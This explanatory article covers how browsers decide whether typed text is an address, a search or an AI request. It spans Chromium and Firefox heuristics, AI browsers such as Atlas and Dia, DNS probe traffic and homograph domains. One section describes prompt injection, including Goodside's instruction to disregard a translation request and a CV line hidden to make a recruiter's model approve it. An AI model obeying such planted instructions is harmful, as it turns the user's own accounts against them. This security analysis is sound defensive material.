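# Input fields that accept both addresses and instructions

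## Addresses, queries and instructions in one field

Many programs have a text field that accepts more than one kind of input. A browser's address bar takes web addresses and search terms. A command line takes commands and the file names and addresses they act on. An AI browser, meaning a browser with a built-in language model, may take addresses, search terms and plain-language requests in the same field. The program has to determine which kind of input it has received before acting on it, and it usually does this without showing the user.

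What the software does with a string defines its input type better than what the string looks like. An address is a string that the software uses to find something and open it. A query is a string that it sends to a search engine, which returns a list of matches. An instruction is a string that it carries out. A shell (the program behind a command line) runs the string, and a language model answers it or acts on it. The same string can be all three. *Omnibox Docs Part 1* (pkasting, 2017), a design document for Chrome's address bar, describes a user who often visits `moma.org` and occasionally visits an internal company site called `moma`. The string `moma` could be the start of the first address or the whole of the second. It is also a reasonable search for a museum, and a language model could treat it as a request to talk about the museum.

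### How the boxes merged

Most browsers still had separate boxes for addresses and queries when Google released Chrome in September 2008, according to Domain Name Wire's *Will Google Chrome hurt the domain industry* (2008). Chrome had a single field, which Google advertised as "One box for everything". Domain Name Wire suspected a commercial motive, since Google would rather have people pass through its search engine than go straight to a site. pkasting, who helped build the combined field, which Google calls the omnibox, says that one box saves users from having to choose between two at the start of every interaction. The two explanations are compatible, and pkasting concedes that the groups at Google who run the suggestion servers have an interest in people searching more.

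The software now made the decision instead of the person, and pkasting worried about this. The document contrasts "predictable" interfaces, which users can model in their heads, with "magic" ones, which guess what users want and infuriate them when the guess is wrong. Chrome's designers wanted some of each, so they adopted the rule that users should be able to know for certain what Enter will do before they press it.

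Goodger (2009), in *Get to know the Omnibox*, reported from Chrome's usage statistics that many people were not yet taking full advantage of the box's search function. Atwood, in *The Web Browser Address Bar is the New Command Line*, noted that people could also type currency conversions, arithmetic, flight numbers and even snippets of program code into the address bar.

AI browsers then added instructions. In September 2025 Google promised that American users of Chrome could put long, many-part questions to AI Mode, its AI search, from the address bar. By February 2026 the bar had a menu for attaching images, files and the contents of recent tabs (9to5Google, *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar*, 2026). AI Mode in the address bar reached Britain in August (Cubbins, *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK*, 2026). OpenAI went further in October 2025 with Atlas,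 a browser whose single box read "Ask ChatGPT or type URL" and whose agent mode could click through websites for the user. OpenAI has since dropped Atlas as a product but kept the idea. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

### What a wrong guess can cost

The harm from a misreading depends on what the software can do afterwards. Text misread as an address opens the wrong page, which may be a fake with a password form, but the person still has to type the password in. Text misread as a query goes to a search company, which matters if the text was private, and the search returns links that do nothing until somebody clicks one. If the text goes to a language model that can only answer, the likely harm is a false or slanted answer. A model that can also read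 open tabs can access more private material.

An agent that clicks, types and sends works inside accounts where the user has already signed in. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that instructions hidden in a web page or an email could override what the agent was meant to do, leading it to steal data from signed-in sites or take actions the user never intended. To limit this risk, OpenAI offered a logged-out mode, made the agent pause on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, until the user was watching, and barred it from downloading files. OpenAI also warned that these safeguards would not stop every attack.

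A year later, the agent could do more. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can fill forms and send messages in open Chrome tabs and can also download files, while its Chat mode only reads the tabs. The same sentence typed into ChatGPT may therefore produce a summary or a sent message, depending on the mode.

### The parts of an address

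A web address, or URL, has a fixed structure. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browser makers maintain for reading addresses, gives the example `https://localhost:8000/search?q=text#hello`.

| Part | In the example | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Chooses the method of access, here an encrypted web connection |
| Host | `localhost` | Finds the machine to contact; this name means the user's own computer |
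| Port | `8000` | Chooses a numbered channel on that machine; most addresses leave it out |
| Path | `/search` | Asks the machine for a particular page or file |
| Query string | `q=text` | Passes values to the page, here the word to search for |
| Fragment | `hello` | Points to a spot within the page; the browser keeps this part to itself |

The host matters most for trust, because it settles which machine the browser contacts. Whoever writes a link to a site has a good deal of freedom in what comes after it. The query string in particular can hold almost any text, and Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the general standard for such identifiers, notes that people often put a second address inside it. (The "query" in "query string" is a part of an address. A query in the sense of an input type is something a person wants to search for.)

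A URL's scheme, host and port together make up its origin. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that the policy prevents a script from one origin from reading data from another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the user's bank balance in the next. But the policy restricts scripts, so it does not stop an agent from reading the bank's page and then writing an email, as a person at the keyboard could.

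### Parsing, fallback and provenance

Parsing cuts a string into such parts by fixed rules. WHATWG distinguishes validation errors, which are departures from correct form, from failure, and many validation errors do not stop the parser. A space in the path is a validation error, but the parser replaces it with `%20`, so `https://example.org/foo bar` still yields an address. A space in the host causes failure, so `https://ex ample.org/` yields no address, even though the two strings look about equally wrong to a person.

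The result also depends on context. Without other context, the parser corrects `https:example.org`, which lacks its two slashes, to `https://example.org/`. If the same string is a link on a page at `example.com`, the parser produces `https://example.com/example.org`, which is on a different site. The string `hello:world` is a valid address with the scheme `hello`, though few people would call it one.

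The WHATWG URL standard covers strings already treated as addresses, but not the earlier step of turning what a user types in the address bar into a URL. Berners-Lee noted the same gap in 2005. People type shortened forms, such as a bare site name, and programs complete them using rules of thumb that change over time and can cause security problems. Because no standard set of these rules exists, each browser maker writes its own.

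Those rules need a fallback, which is what the software does when its first attempt to interpret a string fails. Atwood describes Chrome's fallback as passing anything that isn't an obvious address to the default search engine. For someone who has mistyped an address, a page of search results is much more useful than an error message. However, a fallback changes the input type, so the software may run a search when the person meant to open a page.

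Provenance, the record of where a string came from, can easily be lost in an address bar. Text pasted from a web page contains the same characters as if the user had typed it. The browser can detect the paste as it happens, but unless it records this, it can't later tell from the string alone that the text was pasted. Provenance matters even for well-formed addresses. WHATWG advises any program that receives a URL from another program never to trust the sender, because the sender will eventually pass on a URL from an untrustworthy source.

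### Commands and data in one channel

Mixed input causes trouble because software can mistake data for structure, which can happen even within a web address. The character `#` marks the start of an address's fragment. If a person searches a site for the programming language C#, and a careless program copies "C#" straight into the query string, the parser ends the query string at the `#` and the site receives a search for "C". To prevent this, the program can encode the character as `%23`. Berners-Lee adds that software must split the address into its parts before decoding them, and must never decode the same string twice. Otherwise the encoded character becomes punctuation again.

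Databases have had a more damaging version of this problem for decades. It arises when a program builds a command in SQL, the language that most databases use, by joining fixed command text to whatever the user entered. If the entry contains the right punctuation, the database treats part of it as a further command. This problem too can be fixed, by using a parameterised query. The program sends the command and the user's value separately, and the database never interprets the value as a command.

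Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw that developers were again joining instructions and user text in a single string, this time for language models. A translation service, for instance, would send the model a request to translate, followed by the customer's text. Riley Goodside had shown that if the text told the model to disregard the request and print something else, the model did so. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and hoped for a fix like the one used for databases, with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and could still be attacked through the data slot. By April 2023, Willison had come to think that a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

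A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's request, the user's question and the text of a web page all arrive in that sequence, and the model has no mechanism that executes some tokens and only stores others. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks it very possible, for this reason, that prompt injection will never be prevented as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, or they can label outside text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

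The post is mostly about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for a system to read instead of accessing the system directly. Its example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The recruiter's software can identify the CV as an outside document and label it accordingly. This is harder in a combined address bar, where text pasted from a stranger's page enters the same field as the user's own instructions. Labels for outside content will not help there unless the browser has recorded where the text came from.

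Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone has tricked it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write usage statistics into its home directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and no way to keep the two apart.

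David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and says the possible harm is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, passing unrecognised text from the address bar to a search engine was a sensible default, but that default needs another look once an agent receives the text instead.

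### Who misreads the string

Mistakes about a string differ in who makes them, and the repairs differ too.

Sometimes the software misinterprets a string that a person would find clear. In *A Box of Many Inputs*, Pike (2025) describes typing the film title "who framed roger rabbit" into the AI browser Dia, which treated it as a question and opened a chat. No attack was involved, and the mistake was only briefly irritating. Pike argues that even perfect question detection would not solve this, because Dia would still have to determine whether the person is asking the question or looking for something with that name. Better guessing helps with this kind of failure, and so does a cruder rule that users can learn.

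In other cases, the person misreads an address and the browser, following its rules, opens it. WHATWG warns that `rn` can be mistaken for `m`, and the digit 1 for a lowercase L. Better classification of input would not catch this, since the string really is an address, but better display might. Berners-Lee asks programs to visually distinguish the user name that may come before the host in an address, because a deceiver can make it look like a trusted site.

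A person and the software can also reasonably read the same string differently. The person sees `https` followed by a familiar name and assumes the string is an address. The parser correctly rejects it as an address because the host contains a space. The harm comes from the fallback, which then treats the string as something the person did not intend. A third party who wrote the string could use this to give the software an instruction that looks like an address to the person. A more accurate parser would not help, nor would checking the spelling more carefully. But pkasting's rule about the Enter key does apply, because a browser breaks it by turning a failed address into an instruction after the user has pressed Enter.

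## How browsers guess whether text is an address, a search or a question

Browsers often misread typed text even when nobody is trying to trick them. Chromium and Firefox are open source, so anyone can read the code that classifies what users type. Chromium is more widely used because Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Opera and Brave are all built on it. The traditional rules in both browsers only choose between opening an address and running a search, yet they take several hundred lines of code.

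### Chromium's three labels

Chromium gives each string that a user types one of three labels. It opens a URL, and it sends a QUERY to the search engine. The third label, UNKNOWN, also leads to a search by default, but Chromium keeps the possible address available in case the user wanted that instead. The tests in Chromium's *autocomplete_input.cc* run in a fixed order, and the first one to give an answer ends the process. In version 140 they go roughly like this:

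1. Chromium tries to turn the string into a valid address, for example by putting `http://` in front of it. If it can't, the label is QUERY.
2. A scheme other than `http` or `https` usually decides the label. If Chromium doesn't recognise the scheme, as with `site:`, the label is normally UNKNOWN, because the user is probably typing a search operator.
3. Chromium checks the host. Spaces or forbidden characters there suggest a search, so the label is QUERY, or UNKNOWN if there is some sign of an address, such as a typed `https://`.
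4. If the host is made up of numbers, Chromium counts them. Four numbers with dots between them form an IP address (the numeric address of a machine), so the label is URL. Two or three numbers are almost certainly a search, unless the user has added a scheme or a final slash.
5. A typed `http://` or `https://` now makes the string a URL, and so does a slash at the end.
6. Two or more other parts of an address, such as a port and a path, also make it a URL. A name followed by `@` and a host gets UNKNOWN, since it is probably an email address.
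7. A port number or a known ending, such as `.com`, makes the string a URL.
8. Everything else is UNKNOWN.

| Typed text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `www.google.com` | URL | It has a known ending |
| `cheese` | UNKNOWN | It is a single word with no ending |
| `cheese/` | URL | The final slash forces it |
| `13.5/7.25` | QUERY | It is more likely a division than an IP address and a path |
| `anna@example.com` | UNKNOWN | It is more likely an email address than a login |
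| `browser.tabs.closeButtons` | UNKNOWN | It has dots, but no known ending |
| `where can I buy meat pies?` | QUERY | It has spaces where the host should be |

Most of these rules are guesses about what people usually mean. `13.5` is a valid way to write the IP address `13.0.0.5`, but hardly anyone types it to mean that. The rule about domain endings can go out of date. Chromium does not recognise a new ending until its developers add it to a data file, and until then a real site under that ending looks the same as the name of a program setting. Chromium's programmers chose UNKNOWN for such strings because the setting is much more likely, and a user who wanted the site can still correct the guess.

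The same rules handle a malformed address such as `https://ex ample.org/`. Whether Chromium rejects it at the first step or the third, it labels the string QUERY or UNKNOWN, so pressing Enter runs a search. In Atlas, a string like this could instead reach the assistant as an instruction. Chromium's first step was once less strict. When its developers discussed sending every string they could not repair to search, one concern was that the change would disturb the ranking of suggestions below the box, and nobody had an obvious way to measure that.

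### Firefox starts with the user's habits

As a user types, Firefox keeps the top entry in the list below the box selected to show what Enter will do. Chrome's designers had the same goal. Mozilla's *Nontechnical Overview* calls Firefox's selected entry the "heuristic result" because it is only a best guess. To choose it, Firefox checks in order whether the text is a word that a browser extension has registered, a word the user has attached to a bookmark, the start of an address the user has bookmarked or often visits, or a valid URL, perhaps after a small repair. It uses the first match and searches if there is none.

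Firefox checks the user's own history before it applies general rules, so two people can type the same letters into the same version and get different results when they press Enter. Each can see the result in advance by looking at the list of suggestions.

Mozilla's code repairs only a few kinds of typing mistake in addresses. It changes `ttp` to `http`, and it has a list of fifteen misspelt endings to correct, such as `.con` for `.com` and `.ogr` for `.org`. It corrects an ending only if it is missing from the Public Suffix List, a list of the endings under which people can register names, so a mistyped ending that is also a real one stays unchanged.

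A browser may also send a valid address to the search engine. The programmers give the example of `christmas:humbug`, which has the correct form, but no program on the computer knows how to open a `christmas` address, so the user more likely wants a search. Firefox does not try to make an address out of text with two or more tab characters, because they suggest a row copied from a table. A question mark at the start always means a search. According to a note at the top of the file, the logic could probably be simpler, but anyone who simplifies it runs a high risk of breaking something.

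Some strings remain ambiguous. When Firefox interprets something that looks like a bare host name or an email address as an address to open, it also adds a search entry so that the user sees both options. Users can turn off the search fallback in a hidden setting, after which Firefox tries to open every string as an address, valid or not.

Firefox also makes some use of how text arrived in the box. If a search begins with the user pasting more than 100 characters, Firefox does not send the text to remote services for suggestions, according to Mozilla's list of settings. This rule is meant to protect privacy, since a long paste may well be a private document, and it does not affect how Firefox classifies the text.

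### When one word could be an office computer

A single word gives a browser little evidence of whether the user wants to open a site or run a search. Many companies run internal sites under bare names, so an employee may type `helpdesk` to open the IT department's page, while someone at home types it to run a search. The browser can look up the word in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that converts host names into IP addresses, to check whether a machine called `helpdesk` exists on the user's network.

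Firefox used to try a DNS lookup first and search only if the lookup failed. In 2010, a user complained in Mozilla's *Add a preference to prevent dns lookup for a single word* that this usually felt slow and that most people who type a single word don't mean it as a host.

Chromium's *Omnibox* explains that single words meant as searches vastly outnumber single words meant as addresses. Chromium therefore showed search results at once and checked in the background whether a machine had that name. If a user typed `helpdesk` and Chromium found a match, it displayed a bar with the question "Did you mean http://helpdesk/?" A user who accepted the offer would go straight to the site the next time. Users could also type `helpdesk/` to skip the search.

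There was a second reason not to let DNS decide. A lookup can establish that a machine exists, but not that the user wants it. The developers give the case of somebody who runs a web server on their own computer and wants to find out what "localhost" means. A browser that trusted the lookup would keep opening that person's own server, which they call "infuriating". (The current code does label `localhost` a URL, because an internet standard reserves the name, so this person now has to search some other way.)

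The "Did you mean" bar depended on accurate DNS answers, but some internet providers intercept lookups for names that don't exist and return the address of a page of their own. Engineers call this NXDOMAIN hijacking, after the DNS code for a nonexistent name. On such a network, every word appears to be the name of a machine, so Chromium would have shown the bar after every one-word search.

### Random names at the DNS root

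Chromium therefore tested the network with code in *intranet_redirect_detector.cc* that made up three host names of 7 to 15 random letters and tried to load them. Such names almost certainly didn't exist, so all three attempts should have failed. If two of them led to the same place, the provider was probably hijacking failed lookups, and Chromium disregarded that place when deciding whether to show the bar. The test ran whenever the browser started or the computer's IP address or DNS settings changed.

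Each test was tiny, but its queries went to the root servers at the top of DNS, which list who runs each ending, such as `.com`. Most lookups don't reach the root servers, because the machines that handle lookups for users have already stored who runs `.com`. A random word has no ending that these machines have stored, so each new word triggers another query to the root. Storing the answer helps little, because the next word will be different.

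*Intranet Redirect Detector or Pseudo Random Subdomain Attack?* (Wessels, 2020) dates the first of these queries to 2011. Matt Thomas, Wessels's colleague at Verisign, which operates two of the root servers, measured how many there were and published the results through APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

Queries to the root servers don't show which program sent them, so Thomas had to recognise Chromium's probes by their form. For APNIC's *Chromium’s impact on root DNS traffic* (2020), he analysed 24 hours of queries to one root server, from 13 May 2020. Names that appeared fewer than four times that day accounted for 51% of the traffic. Nearly all of those names had a first part of 7 to 15 characters, and most of these used only the letters a to z. After all the filters, 45.80% of the total traffic matched the pattern.

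Most of these names probably came from Chromium, although other software could produce similar ones. Their lengths were spread very evenly, as expected from Chromium's random choice, apart from a dip at seven letters and a surplus at ten. Versions of Chromium from before February 2014 always used ten letters, which explains the surplus. In recordings from before Google added the feature, Thomas found that only about 1% of root traffic fitted the pattern. He estimated that the probes made up about half of all traffic to the root servers, or some 60 billion queries on a typical day. He wrote that in almost any other circumstances, this traffic would have been indistinguishable from an attempt to overwhelm the servers.

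Thomas thought this was a poor trade-off because he considered hijacking "the exception rather than the norm". Several readers replied that their own providers did it. Peter Kasting, who had written the code, answered that hijacking was at least very common, and that network operators had often worked around earlier attempts to detect it. He acknowledged that he had no figures to support his claim, and nobody else in the exchange had any either. He agreed that the load on the root servers was undesirable. Thomas suggested sending fewer probes, or using names under a domain owned by the browser maker, so that the maker's servers would carry the load.

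Chromium 87, released in November 2020, disabled the test on Android and gave desktop browsers a way to disable it too. APNIC's *How Chromium reduced Root DNS traffic* (2021) reports that queries to the root servers then fell from up to about 143 billion a day to about 84 billion, a drop of 41%. The difference of 59 billion is very close to Thomas's estimate for the probes, though the comparison is rough because the first release covered only Android and the 143 billion was a peak. Still, the sudden fall right after the release is strong evidence that he had correctly identified the cause.

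### What the repair gave up

Without the probes, Chromium could not tell a genuine answer about `helpdesk` from a hijacked one, so its developers dropped the "Did you mean" bar too. Google's *M89 Enterprise Release Notes* announced that Chrome 89 would stop looking up single words by default. Google cited privacy and the load on DNS servers. The background lookups had been passing people's one-word searches to whoever ran their DNS.

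Companies could restore the old behaviour for their staff, or choose a middle setting in Chromium that keeps the bar but drops the probes. The middle setting suits a company that knows nobody is hijacking its lookups. Chromium 140 still contains the code that generates the random names, but runs it only if these settings allow it. If a company hasn't changed anything, its employees have to know about the slash.

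Firefox 104 likewise turned off its own prompt by default, partly because of Chromium's experience. In Mozilla's *cannot turn off "did you mean to go to..." web search result*, a user had reported that searching for "snl" now produced an offer to visit `http://snl/`. A Mozilla developer suspected the user's internet provider was the cause, but warned that detection was hard to get right and that Chrome's attempt had come to generate a significant part of the world's DNS traffic. Another developer observed that the prompt annoyed the people least able to get rid of it, while technical users could type the full address or change a setting.

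Companies that care more about internal sites can change the default of searching for single words. Mozilla's *GoToIntranetSiteForSingleWordEntryInAddressBar* describes a policy that makes Firefox look up any single word in DNS before searching for it. If the site exists, Firefox opens it, and if the network doesn't respond, it searches. Microsoft has a policy of the same name for Edge, and warns that people will then have to pick a suggestion by hand to search for popular single words. Neither default suits both the office and the home, and a better parser wouldn't change that, because the right choice depends on where the person is and what they want.

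### Adding questions to the choice

An AI browser has a third destination for typed text, a chat with a language model. The grammar of addresses doesn't help the browser tell questions from searches, since both are ordinary words. Google added machine learning to Chrome's address bar in version 124, but only to rank the suggestions below the box. Google's *How Machine Learning improved the Chrome address bar* reports that the team had assumed a page was more relevant the more recently someone had visited it. The model instead lowered the score of pages visited only seconds earlier, because people who land on the wrong page immediately return to the address bar to try again.

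A user's quick return from a page is a useful sign that the browser guessed wrong, though it comes after the mistake. That is soon enough when the user can simply leave the page. The sign would be less useful if the first guess had started an agent on a task.

Pike compared how four browsers handled the problem at the end of December 2025. Dia, from The Browser Company, ran a small classifier on the user's computer. It was a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model that developers often use for sorting text, with one add-on for routing searches and another for spotting sensitive content. The package took up about 160 megabytes and could reach a decision within milliseconds without sending the text anywhere.

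The classifier worked better than a list of question words. It sent "may june july" to search and "may rutabagas be eaten" to chat, and it classified "help me pick shoes" as a request although it has no question word. But it also sent "can of beans recipe" to chat, and gave a different result if the user put "a" in front. It sent "Guess who lead singer" to chat too, because it failed to identify The Guess Who as a band.

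Atlas used a much cruder rule. It sent anything under ten words to search and anything longer to chat, though users could press Command and Return to send a short question to chat. Dia similarly sent anything over twelve words to chat.

Word counts ignore meaning, so it is easy to find text that they misclassify. Pike's own example of a good question for Dia, "how much did atlassian buy the browser company for", has nine words, so Atlas would have searched for it. Adding "please" would have sent it to chat. The full title of *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* has thirteen words, enough to count as a chat message in both browsers. Still, people can learn a rule like this after a few tries and predict how it will treat new text, whereas Dia's users had no way to predict that "a" would matter.

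### Why "who framed roger rabbit" stays ambiguous

Of the four browsers, only Dia took the film title for a question. It even opened a chat for "who framed roger rabbit wikipedia", though the last word makes it fairly clear which page the person wants. This happened partly because the model was weak. A larger model would know the film, but Pike notes that a model of this size can't hold enough knowledge of the world to tell film titles and famous quotations from real questions.

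Dia's classifier correctly identified the title as a question, so better question detection would not have helped. Somebody who has forgotten the plot could ask it in those words.

A classifier that recognizes the film title can guess better, but it will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 people who type the title, 90 want a page about the film and 10 want to know who did it. They all enter the same 23 characters, so a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike. Its best choice is to search every time, which is wrong for 10 of them. In general, if a share *p* of the people who type a string want a search and the rest want an answer, no rule based on the string alone can have an error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That minimum is close to zero for "leather shoes white soles", but it may not be for a film title in the form of a question.

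There are two ways around this limit. The browser can use information from outside the string, as Firefox does when it looks at the user's bookmarks and history first. Or it can make the wrong guess cheaper, for example by putting both kinds of result on one page. (Whether it should sometimes ask the user is a separate matter.)

Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome were closest to the second approach. Both sent every query to their company's own search service, where a larger model set the mix of written answer and links. Google tended to return more links and Perplexity more written answers, but either could return both. Someone who types the title into Chrome and actually wants to know the culprit gets a page of links that probably contains the answer.

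One drawback is that the browser no longer makes the decision. Enter always sends the text to the same place, but the user can't tell beforehand what kind of response will come back. Users also can't inspect the rule the way they can inspect Chromium's list of tests, and the company can change it without releasing a new version of the browser. These drawbacks matter little as long as both outcomes are just something to read.

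### Atlas replaces its word count

OpenAI soon moved away from the simple rule. On 21 January 2026 it introduced an "Auto" mode that switched between ChatGPT and Google "depending on the user query", according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). Two months earlier, it had let users make Google their default search engine. OpenAI did not explain how Auto chose between the two. Auto may well have given users better results, but they could no longer predict the destination from the number of words they typed.

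A more serious kind of misrouting occurred within ChatGPT itself. Atlas could treat a message either as chat or as a task for agent mode. On 4 February OpenAI announced that it had improved the automatic switching between the two, so that fewer users should "get stuck accidentally sending chat messages into agent mode".

OpenAI reported no harm from these mistakes, and a person who asked a question and saw the agent start was presumably just puzzled. But Chromium's labels can't cause this kind of mistake. A wrong label in Chromium leads to a page the user didn't want, whereas in Atlas a remark or a question could become a task for software with access to the user's signed-in accounts. "Fewer" also implies that some users would still run into the problem. Atlas lasted only until August.

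### Chat as an option in Firefox and Chrome

Firefox has an AI window with a chat assistant. It determines what Enter does there in two stages, according to Mozilla's source code as of February 2026. It first applies the ordinary test for an address, and if the text looks like one, it doesn't offer chat. Otherwise, a classifier classifies the user's intent. If the classifier fails for any reason, Firefox defaults to a search.

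Even when the classifier labels the text "chat", the address bar lists the chat option second, so pressing Enter still searches or opens a page unless the user selects the assistant. In the AI window's other input boxes, chat can be the first result, with a search entry just below it. If the classifier wrongly labels text as chat, the user sees an unnecessary suggestion in the address bar, but in the other boxes pressing Enter can send the text to the assistant.

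For speed, Firefox can reuse the classifier's previous result for up to 200 milliseconds while the text is still growing, instead of running the classifier on every keystroke. If someone types the end of a phrase very quickly, the result may be for a slightly shorter version of it. In the address bar, this can at worst add or remove a suggestion.

Chrome also lets the user choose AI Mode. At first AI Mode was a button at the right of the address bar, which sent whatever the user had typed to Google's AI search instead of the ordinary one. Users could turn the button off by right-clicking the bar. 9to5Google reports that in version 145, choosing an item from a new menu expands the address bar into a larger box with a coloured glow and a hint such as "Ask anything". Because the box looks different before the user types the question, Chrome has less need to guess from the words, and users are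 less likely to mistake the box for an ordinary address bar.

Chrome can also suggest questions in the address bar based on the page the user has open. A person shopping for a mattress, for example, might see "what's the warranty policy?" The person still has to select the question, but Chrome then submits text the person never typed.

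## Look-alike domain names and spoofed address bars

Fraudsters write addresses that people will misread, so that the browser correctly opens a site the person never meant to visit. In many fonts a capital I looks like a lowercase l, so a link in an email can imitate a name such as `paypal` by ending it with a capital I. Browsers convert site names to lower case, so the address bar reveals the substitution by showing an i. Letters from other alphabets allow much closer copies, called homographs, which look the same as the original name but consist of different characters.

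### How a browser handles bücher.de

The Domain Name System was designed for names made of the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Internationalised domain names (IDNs) allow other scripts without changing the underlying system. The browser translates the name into those letters, digits and hyphens before looking it up, and may translate it back for display. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a browser given `Bücher.de` looks up `xn--bcher-kva.de` and displays `bücher.de`.

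The translation is called Punycode, and Adam Costello published its specification in 2003, according to Punycoder's *Punycode explained*. It first copies the ordinary letters, `bcher`, and adds a hyphen. It then encodes the missing letter and its position as a single number. In Unicode, ü is character 252, and Punycode starts counting at 128, the first number outside the basic set. The five letters of `bcher` leave six places where another letter could go. Going through all six places for each of the 124 characters from 128 to 251 takes 744 steps, and one more step reaches ü in the place after the b. Punycode writes the total, 745, as `kva`. The prefix `xn--` tells software that the name is encoded.

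This process loses no information, so software never confuses two different names. Computers represent the Latin a as character 97 and the Cyrillic а as character 1072. However, many fonts draw the two letters identically, and people reading a name in those fonts can't tell them apart.

The Unicode Consortium sorts look-alike names into three groups by script. Single-script look-alikes use the same script as the name they imitate, as with `rn` and `m`. Mixed-script look-alikes combine scripts, for example by putting one Cyrillic letter in a Latin word. Whole-script look-alikes are written entirely in a different script from the name they imitate. This last group has been the hardest for browsers to handle.

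### A forged Microsoft and a forged Apple

Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the problem in *The Homograph Attack* in February 2002. They had legally registered a look-alike of `microsoft.com` that used the Russian letters for c and o. Most browsers at the time needed an extra program to open such a name, so most people could not yet have been fooled by one. They suggested that browsers could show foreign letters in a different colour, or compare each requested name with similar registered ones and warn of suspected fraud.

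By 2005 browsers were adding support for IDNs. Eric Johanson of the Shmoo Group, a group of security researchers, warned their makers about look-alike names on 19 January. When Johanson (2005) published the problem on 6 February, Apple and Verisign had not replied. Opera believed it had implemented IDNs correctly and planned no changes. Mozilla provided a setting that turned IDNs off while it looked for a better solution. A comment on the report to Mozilla pointed to look-alikes of the Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal addresses that somebody had already registered on 8 January, before Johanson's warning.

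Mozilla's first lasting fix relied on registries, the organisations that run endings such as `.com`. Firefox displayed an IDN normally only if the registry had good rules against look-alikes. In a statement published by CircleID, Mozilla said its list of trusted endings had 21 entries. Firefox showed names under any other ending in encoded form.

This penalized honest sites whose registries had not applied. In 2010 a Firefox user went to `президент.рф`, whose first part is Russian for "president", and saw `http://xn--d1abbgf6aiiy.xn--p1ai/` in the address bar. The user filed a report, *Cyrillic domain names*, asking Mozilla to add `.рф` to the list. The list could also be too permissive. A later report showed that Firefox displayed a mixed-script copy of one of Mozilla's own addresses because `.org` was a trusted ending.

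In 2012 Mozilla added a test of the name itself, because hundreds of new domain endings were coming and checking every registry's rules would have become burdensome. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that Firefox would now display a name normally if all its letters came from one script or from a few permitted combinations. Japanese names, for example, could mix Latin letters with the three scripts that Japanese routinely combines. Latin could not be mixed with Cyrillic or Greek. Mozilla knew that the test would not catch look-alikes written entirely in another script, such as "scope" in Cyrillic, but said that these had not been a significant problem so far.

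Xudong Zheng registered a copy of `apple.com` in which all five letters of "apple" were Cyrillic. A copy with only one Cyrillic letter would have appeared as `xn--pple-43d.com`, as Zheng (2017) explains in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*. The all-Cyrillic version passed the test for mixed scripts, so Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed an address that looked like Apple's. Zheng also obtained a valid security certificate for the site. Such a certificate confirms that the browser has an encrypted connection to the named site, which in this case was the forged one.

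Chrome might have caught this earlier if its developers had not switched off a standard check for whole-script look-alikes. According to a Chromium code review, they did so because the check would have blocked common names such as the German `bücher`, the Swedish `färgbolaget` and the Russian ending `.рф`.

### Chrome and Firefox disagree about the repair

Zheng reported the problem to both browsers on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers wrote a narrower check that compared the Cyrillic letters in a name with a list of 22 that resemble Latin letters. If all the Cyrillic letters were on the list and the name's ending was in Latin letters, Chrome showed the encoded form. The fix shipped in Chrome 58.

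Mozilla's developers argued publicly, in *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, about whether to copy Chromium's new check. A Chromium developer reported that it affected about 2,800 of roughly a million IDNs under `.com`. Gervase Markham, who had shaped Mozilla's policy, still objected. He argued that the check would penalise people who had bought their names in good faith, since some registries already made sure that a name and its look-alike had the same owner. He also thought it would make Cyrillic a second-class script. Users of Latin letters, he wrote, would be annoyed by the same treatment if the internet had started in Russia and Latin had arrived late.

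Markham also doubted the danger, having seen no case in which anyone lost something of value to a whole-script look-alike. Fraudsters did well enough with simpler tricks. That was a reasonable argument about priorities, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence about targeted attacks, which might never become public.

Daniel Veditz, another Mozilla developer, pointed out that even a perfect registry could not prevent every look-alike, because a domain's owner can put any name in front of it without asking the registry. He was also unsure about Chrome's fix. Nobody knew how many of the 2,800 names were legitimate, or what the number was under other endings such as `.eu`, whose registry accepts Cyrillic because Bulgaria is in the European Union.

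Several people proposed using a person's language settings to decide which names to show in code, as Microsoft's browsers did. Someone who reads no Russian loses little if Russian names appear in code. But many people who read Russian use an English version of Windows, and people share computers. A site's owner also couldn't tell which customers saw its name and which saw code. Language settings also wouldn't prevent confusion between characters used in the same language. A Japanese reader may be unable to distinguish the kanji for "mouth" from the katakana letter "ro", and both belong in ordinary Japanese text.

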